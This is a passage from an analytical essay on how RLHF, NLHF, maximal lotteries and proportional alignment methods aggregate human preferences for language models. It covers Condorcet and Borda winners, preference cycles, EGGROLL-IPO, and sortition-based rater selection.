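| Two rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | Red, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| The same voters without green | Blue, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| Three voters whose preferences form an even cycle | Green, always | Each colour about a third of the time |

The first two results match the arithmetic, which confirms that a real network can follow the theory in a case small enough to check by hand. In the cycle, the three colours have equal Borda counts, so chance variation in training decides which gets a slightly higher reward. With the drift penalty set to zero, the policy then assigns all its probability to that colour.

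The comparison between the two methods is less fair than the paper suggests. The self-play policy received its preference shares directly from the data, while the RLHF policy depended on a learned reward model. With real text, those shares aren't available, so NLHF needs a learned preference model, which this experiment didn't test. The training settings also differed, with self-play running for 30 epochs in batches of 128 and RLHF for 4 epochs in batches of 16 at five times the learning rate. For self-play, the researchers increased a bonus for varied output and filled a tenth of each batch with an even sample of the three colours.

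Those last two aids make the third result hard to interpret. A bonus for variety pushes a policy towards equal probabilities, which are also the right answer in an even cycle. Testing a cycle with unequal margins, like the one that gives 3/9, 5/9 and 1/9, would have shown whether the policy was finding the right answer or just following the bonus.

A chatbot can also write far more than three different texts, and it's unlikely that any one of them would beat all the others. Maura-Rivero and colleagues answer this objection with the Smith set, which is the smallest non-empty group of options in which every member beats every option outside the group by majority vote. This set always exists. For a request to summarise the French Revolution, it might contain many good summaries, and they would accept any of them. Condorcet consistency isn't enough to support this reply, because it guarantees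 nothing when there is no Condorcet winner. But according to Shi and colleagues, Liu and colleagues proved that NLHF chooses only from the Smith set, provided that no two answers tie. How useful this result is depends on the size of the set. In the colour cycle, the set contains every colour, so the result rules nothing out.

For evidence from real text, the appendix to *Jackpot!* relies on two earlier summarisation studies, by Munos and colleagues and by Calandriello and colleagues. In both, methods from the NLHF family beat an RLHF baseline, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. But these methods train a policy to win pairwise comparisons, and a higher win rate with an AI judge doesn't establish that the policy returns the answer a human majority would choose, or that it would still do so if another answer were added.

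## Disputes over majority rule and over whose preferences count

### How often RLHF overrules a majority

The five-voter example in *Jackpot!* shows that RLHF can overrule a majority, but not how often this happens when people compare real answers. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that ordinary labelling practice largely avoids the problem. Their theorem assumes that exactly one person labels each pair of answers to a prompt, so the recorded share who prefer a to b is either 0 or 1. An answer's Borda count is then the number of comparisons it wins. An answer that beats all the others has the highest possible count, so the reward model ranks it first. This holds even if other answers form a cycle or different people label different pairs.

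The assumption is realistic in one respect, since a second label for every pair would double the cost. But it means that the "majority" for each pair in the theorem is one labeller's choice. Suppose a developer draws a labeller at random for each pair in the colour example. Red always beats green, because all five people agree on that. Blue has a 60 percent chance of winning each of its two comparisons, so it wins both 36 percent of the time. Red wins both of its comparisons 40 percent of the time, and the remaining 24 percent of draws produce a cycle. RLHF finds the winner in the recorded labels, but that winner is more often red than blue, even though a majority of the five prefers blue. Xiao and colleagues concede that RLHF's agreement with majorities is "largely incidental", a by-product of the cost of labels.

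The theorem also requires a label for every pair. OpenAI's labellers came close by ranking four to nine answers per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 comparisons, but some public datasets have only two answers per prompt. The outcome can depend on which pairs are missing, as *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows for a population with cyclic preferences. A reward model also has to generalise across prompts. If a thousand similar prompts each have one labeller, it will probably learn something close to the population's average, which again leads to the Borda count.

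Direct evidence from preference data is thin. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 beat every other selected model, although the majorities did not produce a consistent ranking of all of them. GPT-4 was therefore a Condorcet winner, but the candidates were whole models judged over many prompts. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) tested whether the preferences of AI models that judge long answers are transitive, meaning free of cycles. But a cycle in that test means that a single judge is inconsistent, whereas majority preferences can form a cycle even if every voter is consistent.

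In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) added a component for cyclic preferences to a reward model. With a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, this improved the result on a standard test of reward models by 1.23 percent. The gain is weak evidence of how common cycles are, because the researchers had to use synthetic examples of cycles for training and report particularly good results on questions with tied answers.

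It would be better to count how often the Borda winner and the Condorcet winner differ among answers to the same prompt than to count cycles. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that there must be a cycle if there is no Condorcet winner, but a cycle can also occur among answers that all lose to a clear winner. The five colour voters have no majority cycle, yet the Borda count still picks red. Nobody appears to have published how often the two winners differ for human raters.

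One reason may be the cost of collecting enough judgements. Five answers make ten pairs, so 50 raters per pair would mean 500 judgements for each prompt. At that rate, the 233,319 comparisons that *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* collected from people in five countries would cover only about 467 prompts. A few hundred prompts would still be enough to tell whether the two rules disagree on one prompt in ten, which would make the criticism in *Jackpot!* serious, or so rarely that developers could ignore it.

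### Whether the majority should prevail

If 51 people prefer one answer and 49 prefer the other, a maximal lottery always returns the first. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object that this leaves nearly half the population with nothing, and that a tiny change in the data can reverse the result. If two of the 51 change their minds, the lottery always returns the second answer. RLHF without a drift penalty has the same defect.

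Kim and colleagues propose two axioms to prevent this. Let w_k be the share of people who rank answer k first, and π(k) the probability that the policy gives that answer. The first axiom, population-proportional alignment, requires

π(k) ≥ α · w_k for every answer k

where α is above 0 and at most 1, and may depend on the population. At α = 1, the probabilities match the shares exactly. The second axiom limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. Whatever the supporters of answer k report, its probability must satisfy

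π(k) ≤ γ₁ · w_k + γ₂, with γ₁ > 0 and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1

A group of 30 percent cannot push its favourite above 30 percent when γ₁ is 1, or above 65 percent when γ₁ is 0.5.

They add two older axioms. Pareto efficiency requires the policy to favour an answer that everyone prefers, and monotonicity requires that moving an answer up in someone's ranking never lowers its probability. Of the four axioms, maximal lotteries satisfy only Pareto efficiency. Monotonicity fails, for example, in a cycle with the same margins as the earlier nine-voter example, where a beats b by 1 and has a probability of 3/9. If a voter who ranked b just above a swaps the two, a's margin over b rises to 3, but a's probability falls to 3/11. This happens because weakening b helps c, which loses to b but beats a.

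Random dictatorship, which chooses each option in exact proportion to the share of people who rank it first, satisfies all four axioms. But pairwise data don't always reveal people's first choices. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six options. In one population, 60 percent of people rank them a, b, c, d, e, f and 40 percent rank them in the opposite order. In a second, ten equal groups have ten different rankings, and everyone puts f fourth. For every pair of options, the share of people who prefer one to the other is the same in both populations, yet f is the first choice of 40 percent of people in the first population and of nobody in the second.

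Kim and colleagues' method therefore works out which populations could have produced the comparisons. People who rank an answer first prefer it in every comparison, so their share cannot exceed the answer's smallest share against any rival. In the colour example, the limits are 60 percent for blue, 40 percent for red and zero for green, which add up to 100 percent, so they must be the true shares. In the example with six options, f's share could be anything from zero to 40 percent, and no method that uses only pairwise shares can narrow that range. Kim and colleagues tested their approach on recommendation tasks and language models. The method includes a setting that moves the policy gradually from proportionality towards the Condorcet winner, so a developer still has to decide how much weight to give the majority.

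Majoritarians have a good reply. Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe a Condorcet winner as a consensus choice, which is sometimes accurate. Suppose 49 people rank three answers a, c, b, another 49 rank them b, c, a, and two people put c first. Answer c beats each of the others by 51 to 49, so a maximal lottery always returns it. A proportional policy would return it 2 percent of the time and otherwise give an answer that nearly half the population likes least. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their notion of proportionality depends only on first choices. Even with two answers and a 60-40 split, always choosing the majority's answer pleases 60 percent of people, while proportional draws please 52 percent on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). In their survey, Halpern and colleagues also credit NLHF, the training method that approximates maximal lotteries, with optimal welfare guarantees.

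This reply is most persuasive when different people are outvoted on different prompts. A person who is outvoted on the tone of a cover letter may be in the majority on recipes. If the same 40 percent lose every time, as they would in Haghtalab's first population, a higher average does little to help them. To find out which situation is more common, researchers would need to link each person's comparisons across many prompts, but these methods use pooled shares, which discard that information.

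Part of the dispute disappears if the model can give more than one answer. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, a paper listed by the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proposes that a model produce several answers and let the user, or a helper program, choose. The best possible guarantee that the user will prefer one of them to a rival answer rises from one in two with a single answer to three in four with three. A simple case gives the same numbers. If three answers and one rival come independently from the same source, the user's favourite is equally likely to be any of the four, so it is among the three 75 percent of the time.

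Giving a user several answers helps only if the answers differ. In the 51-49 case, three draws from a maximal lottery all give the majority's answer. If a policy instead gives the two answers 51 and 49 percent of the time, three draws include a given user's favourite about 87 percent of the time. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* therefore trains the policy to give diverse answers. The related *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* learns several reward functions, each with its own policy, so that the share of functions favouring an answer matches the share of people who favour it.

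Offering users a choice of answers works well for a poem or a summary. It is less useful when a model has to take a single action on behalf of many people, and it doesn't protect people harmed by the answer the user chooses. Where a single answer is unavoidable, an experiment could give the same people the majority's answer on some prompts and proportional draws on others, then track each person's satisfaction. If a stable minority were much more satisfied under proportional draws and the majority were only slightly less satisfied, the case for maximal lotteries would be much weaker. No experiment will settle the rest of the disagreement, which is about fairness.

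### Whether developers or the public should supply the preferences

In *EGGROLL-IPO*, Lamerton, Sarkar, Maura-Rivero and their colleagues object that the leading AI companies align their models to documents they write themselves, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, instead of to users' preferences. They describe this as "an organisational choice rather than a technical necessity". Their paper, also listed by ICML, proposes a way for a population to train a shared model directly.

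Written rules have some advantages over votes on answers. Outsiders can read and criticise a published document before a company trains on it. The document can cover rare situations where no one has compared answers, and it can forbid help with making a poison no matter how many users would vote for the recipe. Votes also come from the people who read the answers, who may not be the people the answers harm. A LessWrong post, *Can AI learn human societal norms from social feedback*, adds that fine-tuning on population feedback could punish ideas simply for being unpopular.

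Still, a written document doesn't avoid the problem of aggregation. Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution is itself made by aggregating preferences over principles, and that someone must use discretion when those principles conflict. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) warns that aligning a model to a fixed set of preferences could lock in today's values as social norms change. A company can revise its document, but users have no vote on whether it does.

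### How EGGROLL-IPO works

EGGROLL-IPO uses evolution strategies, a family of training methods that don't calculate gradients. The trainer makes many copies of the model, adds a small random change to each one's parameters, and gives each copy a score, called its fitness. The shared model then moves towards the changes that scored well:

θ_new = θ + (η / N) · (F₁ε₁ + … + F_Nε_N)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, ε_i for the random change to copy i, F_i for its fitness, N for the number of copies and η for the step size. EGGROLL reduces the computing resources this requires for large models by building each change from small matrices.

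A worker can test a copy of the model against its own user's preferences and send back only F_i, a single number. This requires less communication than ordinary gradient-based training, in which workers exchange large arrays of numbers. Lamerton and colleagues say that exchanging these arrays prevents different workers from contributing different preferences. Their claim is too strong, since federated versions of RLHF already let separate groups score a shared model's answers and return their rewards.

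The remaining choice is what number to send. The obvious one is +1 if the user prefers the copy's answer to a rival and −1 otherwise, but according to Lamerton and colleagues, naive aggregation of this kind leads back to the Borda count. They use the loss from identity preference optimisation (IPO) instead. For a pair in which the user prefers y⁺ to y⁻, the standard form is

loss = (h − 1/(2λ))², where h = ln[π(y⁺)/π_start(y⁺)] − ln[π(y⁻)/π_start(y⁻)]

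Here h measures how much more the policy has raised the probability of the preferred answer than that of the other, relative to the starting model, and λ is again the weight on drift. If a share p of people prefer a to b, the average loss is lowest when h for a over b is (2p − 1)/(2λ). The numerator is the majority margin divided by the number of voters, the same quantity that defines a maximal lottery. In the online version, both answers come from the current policy, so an answer has to do well against the answers the policy now tends to give, and a big win over an answer it now rarely gives counts for little. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* showed that IPO is equivalent to Nash Mirror Descent, an algorithm for NLHF.

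How close this comes to a maximal lottery depends on λ. In the 51-49 split, if the starting model gives both answers equally often and λ is 0.2, the value in the reward paper, the policy ends up giving the majority's answer about 51.2 percent of the time. For that to reach 99 percent, λ would have to fall to about 0.002. With an ordinary penalty, then, the method is nearly proportional in this case. Kim and colleagues might welcome that, but it isn't what the argument from Arrow's axioms supports.

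Lamerton and colleagues ran three controlled experiments, on cyclic preferences, independence of irrelevant alternatives, and convergence when the model generates whole sequences of text. They report in their abstract, without figures, that the IPO loss outperformed the ±1 score. Both methods used EGGROLL, so the comparison isolates the effect of the loss. It doesn't establish that evolution strategies perform as well as gradient-based training, or that the system would work with real people contributing preferences from their own machines.

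Two other papers suggest problems it might have. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that repeated IPO training can oscillate instead of settling when three answers form a cycle. One of its remedies is to anchor the policy more strongly to a fixed reference model, but this also moves the policy further from the maximal lottery. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) finds that EGGROLL's shortcut can push a model away from a good solution it has already reached. The paper's modified method did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 tests on language models of up to 14 billion parameters, or in nine after correction for multiple comparisons. EGGROLL did not do significantly better in any.

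It is also unclear who should count as part of the population. If people contribute computing power along with their preferences, those with more machines may get more votes. Maximal lotteries resist distortion from duplicate answers but not from duplicate voters, so an open system would need some way to stop one person from voting under many identities.

Choosing raters carefully can make a difference even without a new voting rule. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used a lottery with quotas to choose 145 raters who matched US adults on seven characteristics, including age, religion and education. They fine-tuned Llama models of one to eight billion parameters on the panel's preferences and judged the results against 75 clauses that a separate representative US panel had helped write. The models trained on the chosen panel came first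 under all six methods of combining the rankings, ahead of models trained on the full pool of raters. The test favours them somewhat, because the quotas and the clauses represent the same country. The study also shows that the public can help write a constitution, so developers don't have to choose between written rules and public preferences.

A fair comparison would train separate copies of the same model on a company's document, on a constitution from a representative panel, and on direct votes through EGGROLL-IPO. A new sample of the public could then compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and separate tests could count the answers that would harm other people. If the public preferred the model trained on direct votes and it did no worse on harm, companies would find it hard to justify writing the document alone on grounds of quality or safety.
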